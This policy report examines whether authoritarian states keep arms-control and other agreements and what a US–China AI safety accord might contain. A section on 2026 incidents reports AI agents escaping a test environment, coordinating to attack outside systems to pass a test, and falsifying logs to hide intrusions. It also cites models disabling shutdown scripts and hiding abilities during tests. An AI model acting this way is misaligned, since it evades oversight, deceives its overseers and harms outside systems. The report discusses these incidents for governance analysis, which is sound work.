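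The pattern is similar for membership of international organisations. *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 1816 to 2023 and finds that more democratic states belonged to more organisations over the whole period. In shorter periods, however, the link appears mainly in the 1940s and 1950s and from the 1970s to the 1990s, and it has generally not held since 2000. The data cover membership, so they do not show which states kept the rules. But if democracies were more cooperative by nature, the link should have held throughout.

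Autocrats also have reason to keep agreements that help them stay in power. *Cooperative Autocracies* (Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2018) argues that treaties protecting foreign investors help autocratic leaders stay in power more than they help democratic leaders. Investors have more to fear from an autocrat, so his promise not to seize their property brings in more money. Haggard and Cottiero (2021) describe a less welcome kind of cooperation, in which authoritarian governments use regional organisations to hold back democracy.

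### Personalist rulers and nuclear weapons

The largest differences between autocracies appear in research on who tries to build nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2012) studied the years 1946 to 2009 and identified personalist regimes by scoring autocracies on eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces. Historians disagree about when some weapons programmes began, so they used two lists of dates. Personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4% of the years studied on one list and 7% on the other, compared with 2.7% and 2.1% for all other governments. After allowing for neighbours, military resources and wealth, and leaving out countries with very small economies, the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons were five to six times as high for personalist regimes.

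Personalist regimes might only appear keener to get nuclear weapons because they are bad at building them and take longer. Way and Weeks therefore also looked at when programmes began. In one version of this test, personalist regimes were about 2.5 times as likely as others to start a programme in a given year. But the data included only 15 or 17 starts, and some of these results were statistically weak. The published version of the study, *Making It Personal* (2013), keeps the main conclusion.

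Way and Weeks think that personalist rulers have stronger motives to seek nuclear weapons and fewer people to stop them. Such a ruler often fears a coup and does not want competent generals, whereas a nuclear programme gives him military power that only scientists handle. He can also pay for it while his people go hungry, as North Korea did in the 1990s. Advanced AI might appeal to him for similar reasons, since it could strengthen his armed forces without him having to trust more officers.

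A country that pursues nuclear weapons breaks its word only if it has promised not to, and many of these programmes began before the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or in countries outside it. Compliance with the treaty is therefore better evidence. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has found six states in breach of their nuclear safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. All were autocracies when they broke the rules, and most had personalist rulers. South Korea, a democracy, also secretly enriched a small amount of uranium in 2000, which it blamed on its scientists. The board expressed concern but did not declare a breach, so politics may have affected which countries were found in breach.

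China is hard to classify in this research. Weeks used a classification that treated it as a one-party state throughout. Way and Weeks counted Mao Zedong, but not Jiang Zemin, as a personalist dictator, and in 2012 they wrote that China's bureaucracy could block some policies. Since then Xi has ended the presidential term limit, purged many generals and filled the party's highest committee with allies. If he now rules as a personalist, the encouraging results for one-party states may no longer apply to China. Russia under Putin is closer to a personalist regime. In Saudi Arabia, where the royal family once shared power, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has taken most of it for himself since 2017.

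### Signing what a state meant to do anyway

All these studies face a selection problem, because governments choose which agreements to join. Suppose 80 out of 100 states do not want nuclear weapons and join a treaty against them, while the other 20 stay outside and build them. Every member would comply, even though the treaty had not changed any state's behavior.

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that a researcher cannot tell apart from those that never wanted the bomb. A government might want the bomb but join under pressure from allies, then find that inspections and the threat of sanctions make it too difficult to build one. Or it might join sincerely, and a later government might regret joining but not dare to expel the inspectors. In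 both cases the treaty restrains a government that wants the bomb, but that government has good reason to claim otherwise.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this in their 2016 study *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had seemed about as likely to join. The estimated chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. If the treaty caused that difference, it cut the rate by more than 80%.

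CSIS considers this the most credible estimate available, but not proof. The method cannot fully account for a government's secret desire for nuclear weapons, though such missing factors would need to have quite a large effect to reverse the result. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty to less proliferation and seven had mixed results or found no clear link. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* notes that more than 190 countries have signed the treaty and only North Korea has left, but these figures cannot show how many countries would have built weapons without it.

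The problem is worse for agreements that require little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require only small changes. China would probably keep an easy promise, such as one to screen DNA orders, but that would be almost no evidence of whether it would keep to a limit on training its best models.

### Six agreements compared

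Individual cases can show what these statistics cannot, such as what a government knew and why it acted. Four of the agreements below tested whether authoritarian governments would keep their promises. The United States left the other two, though no breach by its partner had forced it to.

| Agreement | Promise | What others could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | Almost nothing inside laboratories | Large secret Soviet programme |
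| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Strict limits on missile defences | Large radars and launchers, by satellite | One major Soviet breach, later corrected; US exit in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Bases, destruction of missiles and some factories, until 2001 | Missiles destroyed; later Russian breach, according to Washington; US exit in 2019 |
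| Syria's accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention, 2013 | Declare and destroy all chemical weapons | Mainly what Syria declared | Large stockpile removed; some weapons hidden and used |
| Obama–Xi cyber pledge, 2015 | No state theft of business secrets to help companies | Intrusions that victims or security firms noticed | Fewer intrusions, for disputed reasons; later US accusations |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Limits on uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief | Nuclear sites, through regular inspection | Iranian compliance at first; US exit in 2018 |

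The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug enterprise, employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any complaint in the UN Security Council. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

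The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks, although nobody could check that either. Of these six cases, this one best supports the view that democracies are more trustworthy. But the United States also had less use for the weapons. It already had nuclear weapons and did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap substitute. Some Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating, and no inspector could show them otherwise.

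While Biopreparat was still at work, the same Soviet government was carrying out the INF Treaty. By the middle of 1991 it had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors from each country visited the other's bases, observed the destruction and kept a permanent watch at the gates of a missile plant. Moscow had failed to disclose some missiles that it had passed to its East European allies before signing, but it still gave up a whole class of modern weapons.

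The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. According to American intelligence, Russia later developed a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, and disguised the tests. It first fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for weapons meant for ships or aircraft, and then over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. The United States made the accusation public in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the accusation and claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire forbidden missiles.

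Russia's interests had changed, so the end of inspections may not be the only reason it broke the INF Treaty. By 2007 Putin was complaining that other countries, including some near Russia, could build missiles that the treaty banned Russia from having. The United States also detected the 9M729 missile without inspectors, but it could not prove the charge to others without revealing its intelligence, and it had no penalty large enough to make Russia stop.

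Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 because the United States was threatening to bomb it after a sarin attack near Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation had shipped them out by June 2014. But inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons kept finding gaps in the declaration. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the organisation and the United Nations held Assad's government responsible. Russia then vetoed an extension of their mandate. After Assad fell in December 2024, the organisation estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected with chemical weapons, far more than he had declared.

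The research gives reason to distrust personalist rulers like Assad, and he did cheat. Even so, the agreement removed most of his known stockpile during a civil war. The inspectors were good at confirming what Syria declared but much less able to find what it had hidden. Any member of the convention can demand a surprise inspection of a suspected site, but none did so in Syria.

### The 2015 promise on cyber theft

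The cyber pledge is especially relevant because Xi himself made it and it concerned software. He and Barack Obama agreed in September 2015 that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. The agreement did not ban ordinary spying, so stealing the plans for a jet engine might break it if the plans went to an aircraft maker but not if they went to an air force.

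The following year, the American security company FireEye published intrusion counts in *Redline Drawn*. It tracked 72 groups it believed to be based in China. They had about 60 active intrusions a month into corporate networks in early 2013 and fewer than 10 by May 2016. If the pledge had caused the decline, it would be an impressive example of a Chinese leader keeping his word without formal inspection.

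However, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking that May, and security companies were exposing the groups' methods. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and suppressing corruption, which would have reduced hacking that officers did for private profit. The work may also have passed to more skilful hackers at the Ministry of State Security, whom FireEye was less likely to notice. The company could count only the intrusions it detected, and it could not always tell commercial theft from ordinary spying.

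American officials later accused China of breaking the promise. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that Chinese activity had gone beyond the agreed limits, though he accepted that it had fallen sharply after 2015. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less to gain from pleasing the United States. The promise probably strengthened a decline that other pressures had started. Just before Xi's visit, the Obama administration had been preparing sanctions on Chinese companies, so fear of sanctions may explain both why Xi made the promise and why China reduced its activity.

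### When the United States was the one to leave

Soviet conduct under the ABM Treaty was mixed. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow denied the breach for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. But the United States ended the treaty. George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001 because he wanted to build defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea. The Senate's approval of the treaty in 1972 did not stop him from withdrawing.

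The Iran deal had even less protection. Obama never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, and Trump left it in May 2018 although nuclear inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within its limits. Iran stayed within those limits for about another year, then began to exceed them, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade. So an authoritarian government kept a closely inspected promise while it received the benefits, and for a while after its elected partner withdrew them. Fairley and colleagues list other American exits, including those from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, and note that other democracies have also left international bodies or considered leaving.

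Leaving an agreement openly does less harm than cheating on it in secret. Russia had six months to prepare for the end of the ABM Treaty, whereas Western governments had little defence against Soviet smallpox because they did not know about it. But from Beijing's point of view, a lawful American exit could still do serious harm. If China had slowed its AI development in return for access to chips, and a new American president then cut off the chips, China could not recover the lost time.

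### Regime type, detection and interest

A simple way to compare these influences is to ask when cheating would pay. Roughly, it pays when

gain from cheating > chance of detection × loss if detected.

If a government would gain 10 from cheating and lose 40 from being caught, cheating is worthwhile when the chance of detection is 10% but not when it is 50%. Regime type can affect both the chance of detection and the size of the loss. A closed society is better at keeping secrets, and a ruler whom no one at home can punish loses less when cheating is exposed. Verification raises the chance of detection under any type of regime.

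The Soviet Union of the late 1980s is the most useful comparison, because the same government was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention while keeping the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Its political system therefore cannot explain the difference. Inspectors were at its missile plants but not in its biological laboratories, and Mikhail Gorbachev had a stronger interest in the INF Treaty because he wanted American missiles out of Europe. Both factors favored the INF Treaty, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

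Regime type still matters, above all because it affects what a government can hide. Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees, yet kept its secret for over 15 years. A programme of that size in a country with a free press would have been much more likely to leak. The known cases may make authoritarian governments look better than they are, since historians can count only the breaches that someone discovered. An agreement with China therefore needs stronger checks than one with Britain. Personalist rule is a reason to strengthen them further, because fewer officials could stop the leader if he decided to cheat.

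Detecting violations is not enough if a government loses too little when it is caught. Investigators caught Assad using chemical weapons, but Russia's veto helped protect him. Either side's interests can also change. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal despite good inspections and its own democratic constitution. Such changes can happen quickly, and Putin was complaining about the INF Treaty only twenty years after Gorbachev signed it.

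## Finding what the governments have in common

Governments keep promises more reliably when the promises serve their interests, so negotiators need to know what each government wants from AI and what it fears. They can start with official texts, but what a government has made its companies do, or given up itself, is better evidence. A government can warn of catastrophe without changing what it does, and it may do so to look responsible or to slow down a rival.

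### What China writes and what it enforces

China's fullest official account of AI risk is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote it under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development, perhaps beyond what people can predict or control. The framework calls for shared principles for dealing with catastrophic risks, and for AI to always stay under human control. It also describes behaviours that most American safety researchers would recognise, including models that disabled their shutdown scripts, hid their abilities during tests, and broke into real outside systems to get better scores.

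These worries have grown with each edition. According to Digi24's *Cum se pregătește China pentru riscul ca inteligența artificială să scape*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, the 2024 edition did not rule out AI one day acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The 2025 edition added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern that year about loss of control and the misuse of open-source models, alongside the Communist Party's usual focus on information content.

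Companies do not have to follow the framework. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told state television that it is guidance, though regulators can use it to judge a company. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state radio report, an official at the internet regulator admitted that China still lacks regular professional testing of models' guardrails. TC260 itself calls promoting innovation the first priority.

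China's binding rules mostly concern what chatbots tell the public. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. TC260 published a technical standard for these assessments in 2024. It lists 31 risks, which begin with content that violates "core socialist values" and do not include loss of control. It also requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. China has therefore shown that it will hold back a product until it passes a test, but the test is largely about censorship.

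Rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, come closer to the dangers that a minimal agreement would cover. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* describes a May 2026 policy in which China's internet regulator and two other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk. The agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun to draft a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, believes it would be the first in the world. Whether the final standard requires companies to delay an unsafe agent will be better evidence of China's priorities than the framework is.

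Other signs are mixed. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in September 2026. The newsletter also reported that in February a think tank under the industry ministry added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark. But another issue describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control, though it ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, dates from February 2025. It is mainly a network of existing universities and think tanks that represents China abroad, and it has no power to stop a release.

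### China's refusal to slow down

Two days after Amodei called for slower development in September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo was answering an accusation as well as a proposal, because the journalist's question had also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American security, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*.

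Guo was more accommodating the next day. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he calls for countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards" to keep AI under control, and for the United Nations to be the main channel for global governance. The slowdown Beijing rejected came from an American company that also wanted to cut off China's supply of chips, so the rejection leaves room for other limits. But Guo offered no limit that would hold back a Chinese laboratory. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian report based on Bloomberg, concludes that China's leaders treat regulation at home and competition abroad as separate matters, and are not yet willing to accept outside limits on development.

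China sometimes holds back its own companies. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, points to tighter rules, a willingness to slow model releases and a hard line on imports of Nvidia chips. She thinks these make sense if Beijing sees AI as a decade-long contest over whose systems developing countries use and who sets the rules. If she is right, China has room for some caution now, but that caution is not good evidence that it fears catastrophe.

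### The American government and the American states

In public, Trump is much less worried than Chinese officials. In September he told Nvidia's chief executive that "the robots will not be taking over" and called the idea a hoax, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). That warning is hard to reconcile with the "joint guardrails" he promised a day later. He may object only to rules made by an international body and be open to moderate ones that he negotiates with Xi himself, or he may not have settled on a policy.

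His administration has taken AI risk more seriously than he suggests, but it has relied on voluntary measures. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes an executive order that Trump signed in June. The order tells federal agencies to design a scheme in which companies give the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before release. Companies can decline, and the order rejects compulsory licensing. The main federal guidance on managing AI risk is also voluntary.

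American companies face stricter duties from the states. California makes them report critical safety incidents, including theft of model weights and loss of control, and New York has passed a law that requires reports within about 72 hours. On 18 November California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that go much further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists independent testing throughout a model's development and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human help. These are only proposals, and the US Constitution forbids states from making treaties. But if California enacted them, most leading American laboratories would have to follow the kind of rules a treaty might contain.

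The United States and China have made their largest sacrifices on AI to compete with each other, and neither has made a comparable one to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The United States gives up chip sales, and China discourages purchases of Nvidia chips that its laboratories could use. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the two leaders promised more cooperation on AI within days of new American chip curbs, with China threatening countermeasures.

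### Russia and the Gulf monarchies

Russia's published positions focus more on foreign dominance and weapons than on loss of control. In November 2023 Putin told a Moscow conference that banning AI was impossible and that Russia could not accept a foreign monopoly of systems trained mainly on Western material. In December 2024 Russia, Belarus and North Korea cast the only votes against a United Nations General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 states supported. Russian diplomats argue that the existing laws of war are enough. A limit on training frontier models would hardly restrict Russia now, but Moscow might see it as a way to keep Russia behind.

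The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia signed the non-binding Bletchley Declaration of 2023, along with the United States and China. In it, 28 countries and the European Union recognised that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". GCSP also counts the UAE among the governments with a framework for frontier risks, but the framework belongs to G42, an Abu Dhabi company. G42 has committed to examining a model more closely as its capabilities cross set thresholds. The UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, so the company's policies are closer to government policy than an American laboratory's are, but they are still not law.

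G42's concessions for access to American technology are a better guide to Emirati interests. The company agreed to remove Chinese equipment and sell its Chinese investments, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. This suggests that the UAE would accept demanding conditions in return for chips, whatever it thinks about catastrophic risk.

### Different meanings of "safety" and "human control"

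GCSP finds that governments repeatedly raise the same four dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and AI that its operators cannot control. This agreement is real but weaker than it looks, because governments use some of the same words to mean different things.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* uses both words to translate it in the title of a state think tank's report. That report's four authors included someone from the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. In Framework 3.0, TC260 counts foreign export controls among the safety risks of AI because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. OhmyNews' Korean article *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* points out that the framework also covers information that threatens the state's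 ideology, and that its principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty. If a treaty required its members to reduce "AI safety risks" without defining them, China could argue that American chip controls violated the treaty.

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, has warned that misuse of AI could endanger critical infrastructure, political security and ideological stability, according to Vesti.bg. In official Chinese usage, "political security" means above all the Communist Party's hold on power. A democracy can help protect China's power grid from a runaway AI agent without helping to protect the Party from criticism. Cooperating against mass persuasion without also protecting the Party is harder, because American officials may be thinking of foreign interference in an election while their Chinese counterparts may be thinking of their own citizens organising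 a protest.

"Human control" is also ambiguous. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which cites Xinhua. Bessent spoke of human involvement in major military actions. China's agent policy would leave the final decision to the user. A system could satisfy one of these requirements and fail another. None of them specifies which humans should be in control, so an obedient AI that a dictator used to run a police state would be fully under human control.

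The two governments' views are closest when they describe particular events. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, warns of models that break out of a test and enter outside computers, and American officials have had to deal with such a case.

### When AI agents broke into outside systems

The incidents of 2026 are the best test so far of whether a shared danger changes what governments do. In July, more than 1,200 agents escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them, coordinated on a makeshift message board and attacked outside systems. They were trying to pass a test that they expected to fail, according to National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*. No agent alerted a researcher, and OpenAI did not notice until one of the targets began to track the attack. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide it, and that Australia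 later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Chinese models can cause similar problems. Digi24 reports that in August Kimi K3, a model built by the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the barriers of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute. Chinese technology also helped with the investigation in July, and this required no agreement between the governments. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse the intrusion because American models with tighter restrictions had proved less useful.

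The incidents changed what officials talked about. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Two weeks later, TC260 included the same danger in its framework. Newsom's proposals in California followed dozens of incidents. Companies took some precautions too. *AI Safety in China* reported in October that Kimi was curbing cyber offence.

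The incidents may also have encouraged Trump and Xi to set up their AI safety channel in September, but they cannot be why talks began, since Bessent had already said in May that the two countries would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. The channel also needs domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on when to share those reports.

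The incidents did not persuade either government to slow AI development. Within about two months of the July attack, Beijing had rejected calls to slow down as fear-mongering, and Trump had called the fears behind them a hoax. Each government could also see its rival as the source of the danger. According to Outlook India, Chen wrote in September that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure, and he wanted stronger defences. So far, shared danger has led to precautions that demand little of either government and do not slow the race. A far worse incident might have a stronger effect, as Chatham House expects, but it might also make each country more determined to have the best cyber defences and the best models.

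### Research that rivals could share

Governments can cooperate on some safety research without slowing down, as long as the work does not help a rival too much. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared four areas of research and considered four ways in which cooperation could go wrong:

1. It could make AI more capable everywhere. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them better behaved but also more useful.
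2. It could help the rival more than oneself, which matters most to the country in the lead.
3. It could reveal sensitive information.
4. It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

Verification methods looked promising for cooperation, as did protocols, which are shared procedures for work such as testing a model or handling an accident. Countries can often discuss both without exchanging their best models or training secrets.

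Bucknall and colleagues were more cautious about the other two areas, joint evaluations and shared infrastructure. To test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators need to know which steps are hard, and that knowledge is itself dangerous. Shared infrastructure would give each country a way into computer systems the other relied on. Allies might accept these risks, but the United States and China have much less reason to.

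Bucknall and colleagues compared only the risks of cooperation. They did not try to measure its benefits or find the best areas overall, so a favourable verdict means that working together on verification is fairly safe, though the methods might still fail. There are encouraging precedents, however. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet launch would have threatened Americans too, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. American and Soviet scientists also worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests.

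American and Chinese scientists already have some practice working together on AI safety. Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign partners of American researchers in the field since 2017, although most American papers have no foreign author. Official contacts have been less productive. In *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (Axios, 2026), a China specialist said that Beijing had used talks under the Biden administration mainly to gather information, and had often sent diplomats without technical expertise. If China sent technical experts to later talks, she would take that as a sign that the talks were serious.

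### When restraint becomes worthwhile

Two governments can both fear a catastrophe and still race towards it. A simple game with invented numbers shows why. Each of two countries chooses to race or to hold back. Without a catastrophe, each gets 60 if both make the same choice. If only one races, it takes the lead and gets 100, while the other gets 20. If either country races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. The table gives one country's average payoff, which is its payoff without a catastrophe multiplied by the chance of avoiding one.

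| What the countries do | Payoff to one country | At *p* = 0.1 | At *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It races alone | 100 × (1 − *p*) | 90 | 50 |
| Both race | 60 × (1 − *p*) | 54 | 30 |
| It holds back alone | 20 × (1 − *p*) | 18 | 10 |

When *p* is 0.1, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing earns it 90 instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 54 instead of 18 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 54, although both would have got 60 by holding back. Even if each trusted the other to hold back, each would still gain 30 by racing, so an agreement would need a penalty larger than 30.

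When *p* is 0.5, cheating on a rival that holds back no longer pays, because it earns 50 instead of 60. The change comes where racing alone is worth exactly as much as mutual restraint:

100 × (1 − *p*) = 60, so *p* = 0.4.

Above 0.4, a selfish government will hold back if it is sure that its rival will too. But if its rival races, its best reply is to race, since 30 is better than 10. The countries can therefore settle into either mutual restraint or a mutual race, depending on what each expects of the other.

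This is why assurance matters more than goodwill once the danger is high enough. At *p* = 0.5, suppose a government thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival will hold back. Holding back is the better choice when

60*q* + 10(1 − *q*) > 50*q* + 30(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be more than two-thirds. A government that wishes its rival well but puts *q* at one-half will race, while a hostile government that puts it at 90% will hold back. Verification helps by giving each government a reason to raise its estimate. As the danger grows, governments need less assurance. At *p* = 0.7 it is enough to think that the rival has a 29% chance of holding back.

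The threshold of 0.4 depends on the invented payoffs. If being the sole leader were worth 200, the danger would have to exceed 0.7 before restraint made sense, so leaders who expect AI to give them a decisive advantage will accept much more risk. Each country in the game also chooses only once, but real governments can move in small steps and respond to each other, which makes restraint safer to try.

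The two governments may also disagree about *p*. Trump's talk of a hoax implies a value close to zero, and the Chinese think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority probably also assumed a low value. If Beijing came to believe that *p* was 0.5 while Washington still put it at 0.1, Washington would race whatever Beijing did. Beijing's best reply would then be to race too, even though it saw a 50% chance of catastrophe. Inspections would not help, because they would only confirm that the other side was racing. Washington would first have to be convinced of the danger or face a penalty that outweighed the benefits of racing.

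## Choosing the limits and writing them so they can be checked

Two governments can fear the same catastrophe and still disagree about what to forbid. An agreement against "dangerous AI" would settle little, because each would apply the phrase to the other's work. A specific limit is more likely to last if it passes four tests:

1. **Severe harm to all parties.** Crossing the line would endanger the country that crossed it as well as its rivals.
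2. **Little advantage forgone.** A government that keeps the limit gives up little that it values.
3. **A clear boundary.** Officials who distrust each other would still agree on whether an act had crossed the line.
4. **A noticeable breach.** Other governments would have a fair chance of finding out.

These tests follow from the earlier calculation of when a government gains by cheating. A government has little to gain by breaking a limit that requires it to give up little. Cheating is more likely to be caught when the boundary is clear and a breach is noticeable, and a shared danger gives governments a reason to comply even when nobody is watching.

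The table applies the tests to seven limits that governments, scientists or campaigners have discussed. The ratings are rough, and negotiators would dispute some of them.

| Limit | Severe harm to all? | Little advantage forgone? | Clear boundary? | Noticeable breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only humans may order a nuclear launch | Yes | Yes | For the final order, but not for warnings and advice | Hardly |
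| A human takes part in major military action | Yes, if a mistake starts a war | No, machines react faster | No | Hardly |
| No AI help with biological weapons | Yes | Mostly | Only with an agreed test | For public models, but not secret ones |
| No autonomous cyberattacks | Yes, if they hit power or banking | No | Partly | The damage, but often not the culprit |
| No AI that copies itself without approval | Probably | Yes | Fairly clear | If copies reach outside computers |
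| No unsupervised AI research by AI | Possibly | No | No | Hardly |
| No training above a set amount of compute | Only indirectly | No | Yes | Usually, for very large runs |

Human control of nuclear launch is the easiest promise to make, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war for him. But the promise covers only the last step, and a president with a few minutes to decide may have little real choice if AI has already analysed the radar data and recommended a response. Foreign inspectors are also unlikely to see the software in a rival's command centre, so the promise depends almost entirely on each state's self-interest.

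Human involvement in other military action is much harder to agree on, because automation offers an advantage in ordinary fighting. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) describes a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November. Most countries supported work towards a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but the conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Activists accused Russia and the United States, both of which develop such weapons, of blocking stronger language.

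Neither the United States nor China gains anything when a chatbot teaches a stranger to make smallpox, so both would give up little by limiting AI help with biological weapons. "Help" is hard to define, however, because libraries also provide useful information. Negotiators could agree on a trial in which some novices use the model, others use only the internet, and both groups attempt harmless tasks that require similar skills. The limit might then forbid the release of any model that more than doubled the success rate of the internet-only group. A rival state could repeat the trial on any public model, but not on one that a government kept for its own laboratories.

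A limit on cyberattacks is less promising, because both governments hack for intelligence and finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to exploit it or repair it. Victims often notice the damage without knowing who caused it. In July even OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking outside systems until a target began to track them.

Limiting AI research by AI would be a much greater sacrifice for a laboratory than limiting self-replication, though people often group the two. A laboratory loses almost nothing if its models may not copy themselves onto outside computers, but it could fall behind its competitors if those models may not help design their successors. It is also unclear whether research is "unsupervised" when an AI system plans and runs a thousand experiments and a researcher approves the list once a week. A foreign government is unlikely to see any of this,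 because it happens inside the company.

A limit on training compute has the opposite strengths. It has an exact boundary, and large training runs need buildings full of chips, which outsiders have some chance of finding. But a large run harms nobody by itself, and the limit would prevent both countries from building the models they most want. It is the easiest limit to check but requires countries to give up the most, and the limits that governments would accept most readily are generally hard to check.

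### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) produced the best-known list of red lines for AI. IDAIS is a series of unofficial (Track 2) meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The group first met in England in 2023 and agreed on its five red lines in Beijing in March 2024.

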